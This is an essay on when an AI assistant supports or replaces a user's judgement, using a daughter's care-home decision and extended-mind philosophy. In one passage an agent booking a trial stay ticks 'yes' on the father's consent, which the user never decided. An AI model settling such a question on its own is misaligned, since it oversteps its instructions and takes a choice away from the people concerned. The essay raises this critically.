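# When an AI Assistant Supports a User's Judgement and When It Replaces It

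## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer requests in ordinary language. People use them to remember, calculate, explain, recommend and decide. Some of these uses support the user's own judgement, while others replace it with the assistant's, and even the user can find it hard to tell which is happening.

Ana has to decide whether her father should move into a care home. He is 82, lives alone and has fallen three times since the spring. He wants to stay in his house. Her brother, who lives abroad, will accept whatever she decides as long as she can explain it. Ana has used an assistant since the first fall to keep her notes on the falls and on her father's medicines. When she begins to think about a move, it adds up the costs of the care home and of paid carers at home. She asks what else she should consider,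 and it lists the risk of another fall, her father's wish to stay, his loneliness and the strain on her. Then she asks which option is better. The assistant weighs these considerations and recommends the care home. Finally, it drafts a message to her brother.

At what point did the assistant stop helping Ana judge and begin judging for her? The recommendation might still have helped her judge, though most people would probably point to it, because she could read it, disagree with half of it and come to her own view, much as she could with a blunt friend's advice. The assistant might already have replaced part of her judgement without her noticing, if she assumed its list of considerations was complete. And if the draft message gives her brother reasons that Ana never thought of, he will mistake them for her own.

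### Judgement, offloading and delegation

Judgement is weighing reasons to settle a question. Weighing means deciding how much each reason counts against the others, and Ana's reasons share no unit: no rate of exchange exists between a lower risk of falling and an old man's attachment to his kitchen. A sum is different, since everyone who adds up the same fees correctly gets the same total. (Even the sum can hide some judgement. Arithmetic cannot tell Ana whether to count her own unpaid hours as a cost of keeping her father at home.)

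The idea of settling a question comes from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi's *Reflection and Responsibility* (2013). On a common view, people are responsible for their thoughts and actions because they can step back, reflect on them and adjust them. Hieronymi objects that reflecting on something does not by itself give a person control over it. Adjusting it would have to be another action, and responsibility for actions is what the view was supposed to explain. She proposes modelling responsible mental activity on settling a question instead. The paper is not about machines, but the model fits Ana's situation well. Ana judges whether her father should move when she answers that question for herself, which is a different activity from overseeing a process that produces an answer, however attentively she does so.

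Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head, such as a list, a calculator or an assistant, to reduce the mental work of a task. In *Cognitive Offloading*, the psychologists Risko and Gilbert (2016) define it as a physical action that makes a task easier by changing what the mind has to process, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated image or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. In an interview with the Psychonomic Society, *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, Gilbert gives the example of writing down a shopping list instead of remembering it. These definitions concern effort and don't specify what kind of mental work the person is spared. Ana therefore offloads at every stage, from the notes to the message, so calling this offloading doesn't show where she stopped judging for herself.

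Delegation is giving a task to someone or something else. Ana can delegate the adding-up and still do all the judging. In delegated judgement, the assistant settles the question and the user adopts its answer without weighing the reasons. People may do this by choice or drift into it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics learning, makes a similar distinction. A person who uses a calculator for arithmetic hands over a narrow, well-defined task and still understands how the problem fits together. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text and other content on request, also lets a person give up the reasoning itself, which the researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call cognitive surrender.

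### The extended mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that thinking can extend outside the head. They claim that when part of the world does something we would not hesitate to call thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into a wall. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 100 on the screen, plus about 200 to select the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, and Clark and Chalmers count this as thinking that happens partly on the screen. They make the same claim about beliefs, using the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere.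 Otto looks up a museum's address in the notebook and walks there. On their account, he believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook, just as someone with a healthy memory believes it before recalling it. Cases like these, in which an outside resource is so well integrated that it counts as part of the user's own thinking, are called cognitive extension.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, the assistant did not take over from Ana merely because some of the work went on outside her head. Her notes on the falls may be part of her memory, as Otto's notebook is part of his. A person can also delegate an operation without giving up the thinking. Clark and Chalmers describe someone who multiplies with pen and paper as delegating some operations to outside media, and they regard the whole process as that person's cognition. The recommendation is a harder case because Ana did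 not write it and had not reached its conclusion before she read it, whereas Otto wrote the address in his notebook. Whether it counts as part of her thinking depends on four conditions that Clark and Chalmers attach to their thesis.

### Why the boundary matters

Ana's brother will want to know why their father is moving. For Hieronymi, to be responsible for something is to be open to assessment because of it, for example as reasonable, petty or courageous, and to be a fit target for reactions such as gratitude or resentment. People are responsible in this way for their intentional actions and for things in their charge, such as a dog that misbehaves or a car with worn-out brakes. Ana is responsible for the move however she reached the decision, because she is the one who arranges it. But her brother can assess whether she gave their father's wishes enough weight only if she weighed the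 reasons herself. If she simply adopted the recommendation, he can still blame her for trusting it, much as he might blame her for the brakes.

The boundary also affects which mistakes to look out for. Relying on external notes has its own risks. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) let people store information for a memory task, then secretly altered it on one trial. People rarely noticed, and they often falsely remembered information that the researchers had added. In the same way, a fall that never happened could become part of Ana's picture of her father's year. She can check a fall against a hospital letter, but she has no similar way to check how much his wish to stay should count.

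Handing over a judgement can also distort people's sense of how well they are doing. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave people diagnostic decisions to make, with varying amounts of help with remembering and judging. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who worked unaided. People who offloaded the judgement became overconfident, while those who offloaded both memory and judgement became underconfident. This is good evidence that it matters which part of a decision people hand over to the machine. It is a weaker basis for predictions about Ana, who may well hand over both parts but whose decision, unlike a diagnosis, may not have a correct answer.

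People also learn to judge by doing it. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, describes a review by Trent Cash and three co-authors that separates skills that depend on practice, such as flying an aeroplane or solving algebra problems, from basic abilities such as attention and working memory. The reviewers expect skills to decay if people offload them completely, but think basic abilities will mostly hold up. Good results with a system don't show that a person has kept a skill. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that a person and a system may do better together in the short term while the person's ability to do the work alone weakens.

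But such a loss does not always count against a use. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) holds that offloading is not harmful in itself, and criticizes it only when people offload the very work that a task is meant to build. Clark and Chalmers expect people to become less competent when they lose an outside component of their thinking, just as they would if they lost part of their brain, but don't take this as a reason to deny that the component was part of their thinking. Losing practice may matter little for Ana, since few people choose a care home more than once or twice. It would matter much more for a social worker who advises families on the choice every week.

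A recommendation also depends on whose values decide. Recommending the care home ranks safety above an old man's wish to stay where he is. Ana might rank them that way herself, but if she never considers the ranking, it comes from the assistant's training, its developer's decisions, or perhaps the way she phrased her request. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examines this kind of case, in which people hand over to an AI system their beliefs, understood as commitments that guide action, as well as memory or arithmetic. The paper argues that the effects can reach beyond the individual and change the norms by which a group understands itself. If thousands of families in Ana's position adopted the same ranking from the same assistant, a shared view of what children owe their parents could change without anyone having argued for it.

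*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) adds a worry about commercial incentives. Nobody designed a calculator to maximise the time people spend using it, but companies mostly deploy AI systems within businesses that depend on engagement, so deep delegation becomes an aim of the design. An incentive to keep Ana using the assistant could favour one that gives her a verdict when a question would have helped her more, though it does not obviously favour care homes over carers.

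### Why the amount of use does not locate the boundary

How much someone uses an assistant does not show whether it replaces their judgement. A bookkeeper may use a calculator hundreds of times a day, but she still decides which figures to add and what to do about the total, so it replaces none of her judgement. Ana needs only one message to ask whether her father should move, and if she adopts the answer without examining it, the answer replaces her whole judgement on that question. A log of her use would be misleading, because that message would be one line among months of entries about falls and tablets.

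Research on learning suggests the same. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made work much more efficient without the decline in retained knowledge that the study finds with generative AI. It attributes this to the older tools leaving the reasoning to the student. Temler (2026), in *It's tempting to offload your thinking to AI*, suggests that the problem may be how people use AI rather than whether they use it. She contrasts letting someone else do the thinking with "scaffolding", in which outside knowledge enriches a person's own thinking, as when a teacher comments on an essay instead of writing it.

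Clark and Chalmers count steady use in a tool's favour. They say that if a calculator is always there when its owner needs it, it is part of the basic package of resources the owner brings to the world. Heavy use would then be some evidence of cognitive extension, which is nearly the opposite of the usual worry. The amount of use still matters somewhat, because habits form through repetition and a person who consults an assistant about everything has more occasions to stop weighing reasons. But a count of uses doesn't show how often the person actually stopped.

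OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company, which makes ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September. The figure was 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. These totals include people who wanted a recipe or computer code.

Surveys come closer to Ana's kind of use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a November 2026 study for which Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Daily use appears much less common, at 20% in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, around 35% in Japan and Italy, and almost 40% in Brazil. So a fair number of the young people who ask for advice probably do so only occasionally.

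Adults also ask AI for advice. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026) describes an October poll in the United Kingdom by the Social Market Foundation. Among adults who had turned to AI for personal or relationship advice, more than half found it more helpful than their friends or family. People can find advice helpful and still weigh it, and none of these figures measures how many adopted an answer without doing so.

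### The steps of the assessment

Whether the assistant supported Ana's judgement or replaced it depends on what she handed over and what she did with what came back. The first step is to identify the judgement at stake and the part of it she gave to the assistant. The second is to apply Clark and Chalmers's conditions for treating an outside resource as part of someone's mind. A resource might meet those conditions and still steer the person using it, so the next questions are whether Ana governs her own reliance on the assistant and whether she has good grounds for deferring to it, meaning accepting a view because the assistant gave it. Deference on moral questions needs separate attention.

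The next step is measurement. One can record how often users follow the assistant when it is right and when it is wrong, test what they can do after it is taken away, and look for signs of a shift in everyday use. The last steps are to choose design features that keep users exercising their own judgement and to set norms for the developers and organisations that provide assistants.

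## Identify which part of the judgement is handed over

Ana's decision consists of several tasks, and she can give some to the assistant and keep others. She has to frame the question, gather facts, generate options, weigh them, decide, check the result and justify it to her brother. People rarely do these in order. For example, Ana may look at the costs and then go back to think of another option.

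Engineers have long divided work between people and machines in a similar way. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different level. The paper's scale for decisions has ten levels. At level one the person does everything. At level two the computer offers a full set of options, at level three it narrows them to a few, and at level four it suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At higher levels it gives the person a limited time to object, or acts first and reports afterwards, and at level ten it acts on its own and ignores the person.

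Framing, checking and justifying have no place of their own among the four functions. In a cockpit, training and procedure have mostly settled what the question is before the pilot sits down. Nobody has done that for Ana. "Should Dad move?" and "How can Dad live safely where he wants to live?" are both fair ways to put it, but the second brings in stair rails and a pendant alarm, which she might never think of under the first. So her case needs the longer list. Once the assistant has drafted the message to her brother, and before she sends it, the work divides like this:

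| Part of the decision | Ana | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Asks whether her father should move | Lists four considerations, which narrows what the question is about |
| Gathering facts | Reports the falls and the medicines | Keeps the notes and adds up the costs |
| Generating options | Names the care home and paid carers at home | Adds none |
| Weighing | Reads the result | Ranks the considerations |
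| Deciding | Still has to accept or reject the recommendation | Recommends the care home |
| Checking | Has not started | Does nothing unless she asks |
| Justifying | Can edit the draft | Drafts the message |

This looks modest on the ten-level scale. The assistant suggests one option, which is level four, and nothing happens until Ana approves. But level four applies whether Ana reads the recommendation, disagrees about the loneliness and thinks again, or just reads it and presses send. The levels measure how much authority the machine has, not how much thinking the person does with the authority she keeps. Parasuraman and colleagues do warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Someone who used to weigh options now reviews a recommendation, which can mean anything from weighing the options again in full to glancing at the recommendation.

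### Where to draw the line

The table shows who performs each step, which *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) calls the "execution locus". The paper gives the example of two people who each use AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to generate a core argument. They do very different amounts of the thinking themselves. An assessment has to begin with who performs each step, but this treats the steps as separate, and a step that Ana performs may depend on one that the assistant performed earlier.

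Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, look instead at what goes on in the user's head. Psychologists often describe two kinds of thinking, a fast and intuitive System 1 and a slow and deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, the reasoning that AI performs outside the brain, and then trace the routes from a problem to a response:

- In cognitive offloading, the person starts to reason, gets help from the AI, takes that help back into their own reasoning and then responds. Deliberation stays active throughout.
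- In cognitive surrender, the person has a brief intuition and consults the AI. They may notice whether its answer feels right, but they don't deliberate or verify it, and they give it as their own.
- On "autopilot", the problem goes straight to the AI and its output becomes the response, with no thinking by the person at all.
- Hybrid routes include verifying an answer before adopting it, overriding it, and adopting it first and finding reasons for it later.

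Shaw and Nave use "surrender" both for a single episode and for a general tendency to hand judgement, effort and responsibility to the system. The first sense is the relevant one in Ana's case. She offloaded if she had begun to weigh her father's wish against his safety and used the recommendation to continue, but she surrendered if she had only a vague sense that something must change and adopted the recommendation because it read well. "Autopilot" is hard to apply to someone who had to think of the question and type it, though it suits an assistant that replies to her email before she has opened it.

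These routes explain how two people can use the same help differently, but nobody can observe them directly. Even Shaw and Nave, whose experiments gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong, had to infer the route from the answers.

A different proposal is that the user can hand over a great deal as long as she stays in charge of it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* credits the philosopher Duncan Pritchard with the point that someone who offloads a narrow task keeps the "executive cognitive process". A student with a calculator keeps control by choosing the strategy and evaluating the result. The title of Pritchard's article, *Why technology doesn't normally make you dumber, but agentic AI will*, makes an exception for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. For Ana, keeping control would mean deciding what the assistant should find out, what its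 answers are for, and when she has heard enough.

A user can feel in charge of a judgement without being in charge of it. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) describes a "manager-junior illusion", in which the user sets tasks, asks follow-up questions and sends work back, much as a manager does with a junior colleague. But a real manager knows enough to tell whether the work is correct and complete. A user who lacks that knowledge is only approving the work, however many questions they ask or revisions they request. The paper is conceptual and grew out of Adhikari's own experience of writing a thesis, so it cannot show how common the illusion is. The idea does make executive control a more demanding test, because directing the assistant is not enough to meet it. Ana might send the recommendation back three times for a warmer tone without asking whether safety should come first.

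Adhikari borrows three kinds of cognitive offloading from *Outsourcing cognition*, an opinion article by Jose, Joseph and colleagues (2025). Assistive offloading helps a person's thinking without taking it over, as a reminder app does. Substitutive offloading replaces some of the thinking, as when predictive search completes a query. Disruptive offloading weakens the person's ability to direct and reflect on their own thinking. Adhikari applies these categories to researchers, for whom asking AI to find a reference is assistive, having it summarise papers instead of reading them is substitutive, and letting it decide which questions matter and what to conclude is disruptive.

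Adhikari's version is easier to apply to a single decision. Jose and colleagues define the disruptive kind largely by its effects over time, such as the erosion of recall and self-monitoring, which Ana cannot look for in one evening's conversation. Under either version, her notes are assistive. The recommendation is at least substitutive, because it replaces the work of weighing. But a substitute is harmless if the person goes on to do the work anyway, and we can't tell from the category whether Ana did.

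*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* sets three conditions for belief offloading. The first is dependence, meaning that the system's output is a real part of why the person comes to hold the belief. The second is commitment, where the person endorses the belief, reasons from it or acts on it. The third is sustained conformity, where their later thinking and actions stay in line with the original output. In one of the paper's examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks which grocery store to use, and the AI suggests Waitrose, a rather posh one. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to be seen as posh, though their own values might have led them to the cheaper Aldi. If the AI had laid out prices, quality and distance, and the newcomer had then picked Aldi, this would be ordinary cognitive offloading under the paper's definition.

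The paper is inconsistent about whether the third condition, persistence, is necessary. It first presents all three conditions as necessary, with persistence separating belief offloading from one-off reliance. It then says that a case may already qualify when it meets the first two, and that the third marks the point at which the belief becomes stable. The looser reading fits Ana's case better, because she may arrange the move within a week, and her father will live with the result whether or not her belief lasts.

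A more serious problem with the first condition is that it also covers beliefs the user has judged for herself. Suppose the assistant mentions that loneliness may be as bad for Ana's father as another fall. Ana thinks it over, talks to him, and concludes that it is true. Her belief depends on the output, she acts on it and she keeps it, so she meets all three conditions. Yet she judged the matter herself, and people learn from good arguments in the same way. The paper includes such cases under "assisted" belief offloading, in which the user questions and refines what the system offers. It contrasts them with "automated" offloading, in which the user takes a settled conclusion at face value. Only the automated kind is delegated judgement. The three conditions work well for finding beliefs the assistant influenced, but to find out whether it replaced the user's judgement, one also has to ask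 whether the user weighed the reasons.

### A list, a summary and an agent

The assistant gave Ana four considerations, and three of them favour the care home. The fourth is her father's wish to stay, which a worried daughter can easily treat as a feeling to soothe. The assistant left out the neighbour who calls in every morning and the effects of leaving home on a man of 82. Ana weighs the four considerations carefully and decides on the care home, as almost anyone would.

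Her case counts as offloading under Shaw and Nave's routes, because she deliberated from start to finish. A record of who did what would also show that she did the weighing. The dependence condition gives a different result. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* includes cases in which a system's framing affects which considerations a person treats as important or decisive, and holds that this can happen while the person feels fully independent. *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* (2026) describes something similar among students who let AI set the direction and structure of an assignment and then edit the text lightly. The paper argues that the system has already made the major intellectual moves by the time the students edit.

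Ana did the weighing herself, so it would be unfair to say that the assistant judged for her, though it did much of the framing. A doctor's list would also have left things out, since no one can consider everything. The list replaced her judgement to the extent that she took it as complete and a different, equally sensible list would have led her to a different conclusion. Her father could probably supply the missing items in a minute.

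In the second case, Ana asks the assistant to summarise her notes on her father's year. She has recorded that he started a new blood-pressure tablet in March, that it made him dizzy, and that his doctor stopped it after the third fall. The assistant reports three falls since the spring and a growing need for support, and leaves out the tablet. Every sentence in the summary is true, but if the tablet caused the falls, the main reason for moving him may have gone.

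Ana can reason carefully from this summary and still go wrong. She still weighs the evidence, makes the decision and, it seems, keeps executive control. She handed over only what looks like clerical work. But the assistant treated the tablet as irrelevant by leaving it out, and relevance, unlike a column of fees, is a matter of judgement. The belief-offloading conditions don't help much here, because her view of the year would depend just as heavily on the assistant if the summary were excellent.

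Whether Ana can still see what the summary left out matters more. Parasuraman and colleagues separate highlighting, which leaves the original information in view, from filtering, which shows the person only a selection, as a summary does. *Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge innovation quality in human–AI collaboration* proposes that people who no longer sift information or build the framework themselves lose the material they would need to monitor their own thinking. If Ana reads only the summary, she has little to check it against, so she hands over part of the checking along with the gathering of facts, without meaning to. In her case this is easy to fix, because the notes still exist and she wrote down the dizziness herself.

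The part of the judgement handed over is harder to identify when the assistant is an agent. Ana tells one to book her father a trial stay at the care home. It has to choose the dates, the length of the stay and the room, and perhaps agree to a non-refundable deposit. It also can't submit the booking form without stating whether her father agrees to come, which Ana's instruction did not cover.

Most of the proposed lines between support and replacement assume that the user sees the question. Ana never saw it, so she cannot have surrendered on it, and the nearest of Shaw and Nave's routes is autopilot. The dependence condition does not yet apply either, because she has not formed a belief about her father's agreement. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, she automated carrying out an action and handed over several decisions with it. She kept the goal, but whether she kept executive control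 depends on whether she would have considered the contents of the form hers to decide.

Ana may form a view afterwards. If the confirmation is for two weeks, she may tell her brother that two weeks seemed about right, though she had no view on the length before. Parsons (2026), in *Judging How to Think with AI as a Tool for Thought*, describes a similar pattern in which people give under-specified instructions and then adapt their goals to fit what the system produced. Parsons lists eight kinds of judgement that users make about AI's part in their reasoning, and this pattern is a sign of weakness in "bounding", which means setting the scope of what the system may propose. Another kind is "stabilizing", which means choosing which suggestions become fixed points for later reasoning. It is weak when a suggestion becomes binding without anyone having adopted it. A booking makes a suggestion binding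 very quickly, since everything afterwards has to fit around the dates.

Every errand leaves some choices unstated. If Ana asked her brother to make the booking, he would pick a room too, and she would be annoyed if he rang about each detail. Choosing a ground-floor room carries out her judgement, because it follows from what she has already said about the falls. But nothing she has said implies that her father agrees, and whether he does is central to what she is trying to decide. Her brother would probably ring about that. An agent that ticks "yes" while making the booking has settled part of the original question.

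### Chosen delegation and drift

A person can delegate a judgement deliberately. Suppose Ana has visited two care homes for her father and would be content with either. She is tired of comparing them, so she decides to let the assistant choose by price and distance, asks which is better, and books the one it names. She knows which question she handed over and why, and she would reconsider it herself if her father hated the home.

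Now suppose she asks the same thing but means to compare the answer with her own impressions from the visits. It is late, the answer reads well, and she books without making the comparison. The request, the answer, the booking and every word of the message to her brother may be the same as in the first case. But there she chose to delegate, whereas here she meant to judge for herself and drifted into delegating without deciding to. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the output alone, because they differ in what she intended to judge herself and whether she did.

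*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* uses "belief delegation" for cases in which the user asks the AI to do research but keeps the final say. This term can be confused with delegated judgement, but it means nearly the opposite, because the AI is supporting the user's judgement. The paper also distinguishes intentional belief offloading, in which a person seeks a recommendation and relies on it, from unintentional belief offloading, in which defaults, rankings or framing steer the person without their noticing. The late-night Ana's offloading is intentional, because she asked for an answer. But asking for an answer is different from deciding to be bound by it, and much drift probably begins with a deliberate question.

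People can hand over their judgement without noticing. Adhikari suggests that a user may start a session by trying to evaluate the answers, feel a growing sense of understanding as fluent replies accumulate, and end up just signing things off. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) likewise says that workers may not notice that they are offloading. Experience may not correct this. According to *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, the benefit of handing work to AI is immediate, while any harm comes later and is spread out, so users have little to learn from.

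Drift can also take months. Ana began with notes, then sums, then asked for considerations and finally a verdict. No step was much larger than the one before. Evan Risko, one of the psychologists who defined cognitive offloading, told TIME (2026) that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

A deliberate choice to delegate can still be unwise, and drifting into it isn't always harmful. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because in tasks such as risk assessment it may be best to defer to a statistically better system. That could well apply to estimating the chance that Ana's father will fall again. It applies much less to deciding how far his safety should outweigh his wish to stay, because no system has a record of being right about that.

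Parsons distinguishes choice from drift by the traces that judgement leaves, such as a draft written before the first prompt, a request for counterexamples or a heavily rewritten answer. These traces are useful but incomplete, because Ana might weigh the recommendation for an hour and then accept it unchanged, leaving no trace. Asking her afterwards is less reliable than it seems. She may have adopted the answer first and found reasons for it later, which is one of Shaw and Nave's hybrid routes, and the assistant has already supplied some good reasons. It is better to ask her before she reads the answer. If she can say then which question she is handing over and what would make her take it back, she is choosing to delegate.

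## Apply the extended-mind criteria

Clark and Chalmers compare Otto, the man with the notebook, with Inga, who has a normal memory. Both hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook and goes there. His notebook entry and his wish to see the exhibition explain where he goes, just as Inga's memory and the same wish explain where she goes. They argue that if her memory counts as a belief, his entry does too.

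Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. They answer that explanations of almost everything Otto does would then need an extra step about the notebook, though nobody adds a step about Inga's memory to explain what she does. They also describe a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, so on their view the two men have different beliefs.

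The comparison with Inga is a parity argument because it gives the notebook the same standing as a memory that serves the same function. The argument works well for an address, but less well for a verdict that Ana had not reached before she read it. Clark and Chalmers don't claim to know exactly where the argument stops applying, but they list the features that make Otto a clear case.

### The four criteria

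- **Constant use:** when the information in the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- **Easy access:** he can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** when he retrieves the information, he automatically endorses it.
- **Past endorsement:** he consciously endorsed the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

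Clark and Chalmers are sure that the first three criteria matter. They call the status of past endorsement "arguable", because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever consciously endorsing it.

A low score on the criteria makes something a less clear case of extended mind but doesn't rule it out. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa read the criteria as a definition in a blog post, *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, and Chalmers replied in the comments that they are closer to indicators. He compared them to the features that make Monopoly a game. A similar pastime that lacks those features is less clearly a game, but ring-a-roses can lack them and still be a game for other reasons.

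Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would probably fail several of their criteria, except for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". Few people fit that description in 1998, but many people with phones do now. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers says his colleague Ned Block likes to say that the extended-mind thesis was false when he and Clark wrote the paper and has since become true.

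"The Extended Mind" also allows that other people could hold a person's beliefs. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might serve the other as the notebook serves Otto. A waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals, and a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might do the same in their own areas. These cases depend on a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. An assistant that writes answers is more like a secretary than a notebook, so the paper does not exclude it merely because it does more than store things.

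### Ana's five uses

| Use | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on falls and medicines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total of the costs | Whenever she has fees to add | Yes | Yes | Of the fees, but not of the total |
| List of considerations | No | Only once it exists | If she takes it as complete | No |
| Recommendation | No | Only once it exists | If she adopts it unexamined | No |
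| Draft message | No | Only once it exists | If she sends it unread | Only of reasons she already held |

Ana's notes easily meet the criteria. She wrote them, looks at them whenever a doctor asks about her father, and takes them as true. The summary that left out the blood-pressure tablet doesn't meet them as easily. The assistant made it entirely from her entries, so she had already endorsed each fact in it, but she never endorsed the choice of which facts to include.

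The case for the total is stronger than the table suggests. In the discussion under Aizawa's post, Chalmers accepted that someone can believe that kangaroos cannot fly without ever having thought about it, partly because this follows from other things they believe. The total likewise follows from fees Ana has already accepted. Adding up the fees also resembles rotating a shape in Tetris, which Clark and Chalmers count as thinking without asking whether the player endorsed anything beforehand.

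The assistant's recommendation of the care home doesn't follow from anything Ana has accepted. It depends on her notes and sums, but also on how much her father's wish counts, which she has not told the assistant. *The extended hollowed mind* calls this kind of weighing integrative reasoning, for which a calculator is a misleading comparison.

A recommendation also isn't easily accessible in the way Otto's address is. The address is in the notebook before he opens it, which is why he can believe it while the notebook is in his pocket. Ana's recommendation doesn't exist until she asks for it, however close her phone is, and asking again might produce a different one. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) explains that a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, picks one of the likeliest, adds it to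 the input and repeats the process. If the assistant recommended a care home on Monday and Ana asked again on Tuesday, mentioning the neighbour who calls in every morning, it might recommend carers at home instead. It would be odd to say that she had already believed each recommendation before she asked for it.

Similarly, if Otto had looked up the address in a book just once, Clark and Chalmers would be much less inclined to say that he had believed it beforehand. Ana's list, recommendation and draft are more like that book than the notebook.

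### Trust raises the score

The more Ana trusts the recommendation, the better it scores on the extended-mind criteria. If she asks the assistant about everything to do with her father and accepts each answer at once, she meets the criteria of constant use and automatic endorsement. She meets neither if she reads the answer twice, asks what it left out and rings her father. By these criteria, the assistant is more clearly part of Ana's mind when she is credulous than when she is careful.

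In Clark's 2008 version of the criteria, quoted in *Rethinking human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025), information from the outside resource should be more or less automatically endorsed and "not usually subject to critical scrutiny". This is very close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. If a user usually accepts an assistant's answers without scrutiny, that is therefore evidence both that the assistant has become part of the user's thinking and that the user has stopped thinking.

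The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other. Inga doesn't scrutinise her memory of 53rd Street, and nobody would say that she has surrendered to it. People could hardly get dressed if they questioned everything they remembered. Automatic endorsement is reasonable for an address that Otto checked when he wrote it down. It becomes a problem when the thing endorsed is a verdict that Ana has never considered, and the criteria make no distinction between addresses and verdicts. (How often people actually go along with an assistant's wrong answers is a question for experiments.)

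Aizawa's post gives reason to doubt that automatic endorsement belongs on the list of criteria. It introduces Dotto, a normal man who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face, even though they are always right. If memories had to be trusted, Dotto would have no memory for names, yet he seems to have an excellent one. In a variation, a man who trusts his memory for faces reads a science article and wrongly concludes that such memories are unreliable. Aizawa asks whether the man still has the same memories, and it is hard to see how reading an article could have removed them.

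Another philosopher in the discussion, Daniel Weiskopf, suggested that Dotto remembers the names but doesn't believe them, which would make endorsement a condition on belief and not on memory. Chalmers said that by "endorse" he and Clark had meant roughly to believe something consciously at the time. Both replies seem right, and they allow the careful Ana to check every entry in her notes against the hospital letters without the notes ceasing to be part of her memory. But they don't change the result for the credulous Ana, because Dotto's case shows only that a resource can belong to someone's mind without being trusted. It gives no reason to think that a trusted resource doesn't belong.

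### Repairs to the criteria

The simplest fix is to require past endorsement. Chalmers mentions this as a way to limit what critics call cognitive bloat, the result that anyone with a search engine believes everything on Google. Ana's new recommendation would fail this requirement because she had never endorsed it. But her belief that kangaroos cannot fly would fail for the same reason, unless the rule made an exception for beliefs that follow from others.

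A saved recommendation is a harder case. Suppose Ana accepts the recommendation on Monday without weighing it and saves it with her notes. She goes back to it whenever the move comes up, and by Friday, when her brother rings, it meets all four criteria. She endorsed it on Monday, it is in the file because she did, and she now takes it as given, like the dates of the falls. It meets the past-endorsement criterion even though she still hasn't weighed it, because that criterion requires only that she once accepted it.

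In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler takes this further by imagining an evil demon who controls Elsa's thoughts. The demon never sleeps, so his influence is constant. He causes her beliefs directly, so she can access them easily and cannot help accepting them. To satisfy past endorsement, Gertler adds that Elsa once wanted to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs, took the demon to be virtuous, and willingly let him decide what she should believe. The demon now meets all four criteria for being part of her mind. Yet if Elsa read Descartes and wondered whether a demon was controlling her thoughts, she would surely be wondering about something outside herself.

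Gertler concludes that only conscious states belong to the mind in the strict sense, which would exclude Inga's memory along with Otto's notebook. That is a drastic way to keep the demon out of the mind. But the example counts against the past-endorsement criterion even for someone who accepts the rest of the extended-mind view. If Ana had decided in the spring to follow whatever the assistant advised about her father, she would have given it the same discretion as the demon, on a smaller scale.

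Most people would instinctively require that the trust be earned, but that tests whether the reliance is wise, and the criteria were supposed to settle what belongs to the mind. Ana might add up a few bills by hand, find that the assistant's totals are correct, and stop checking. That is sensible, and it rules out the demon. But Gertler notes that Clark and Chalmers never limit the mind to systems that work properly, and she thinks such a limit would be indefensible. A person's unreliable memory is still part of their mind. Requiring earned trust also helps little with the recommendation, since Ana has nothing to check it against.

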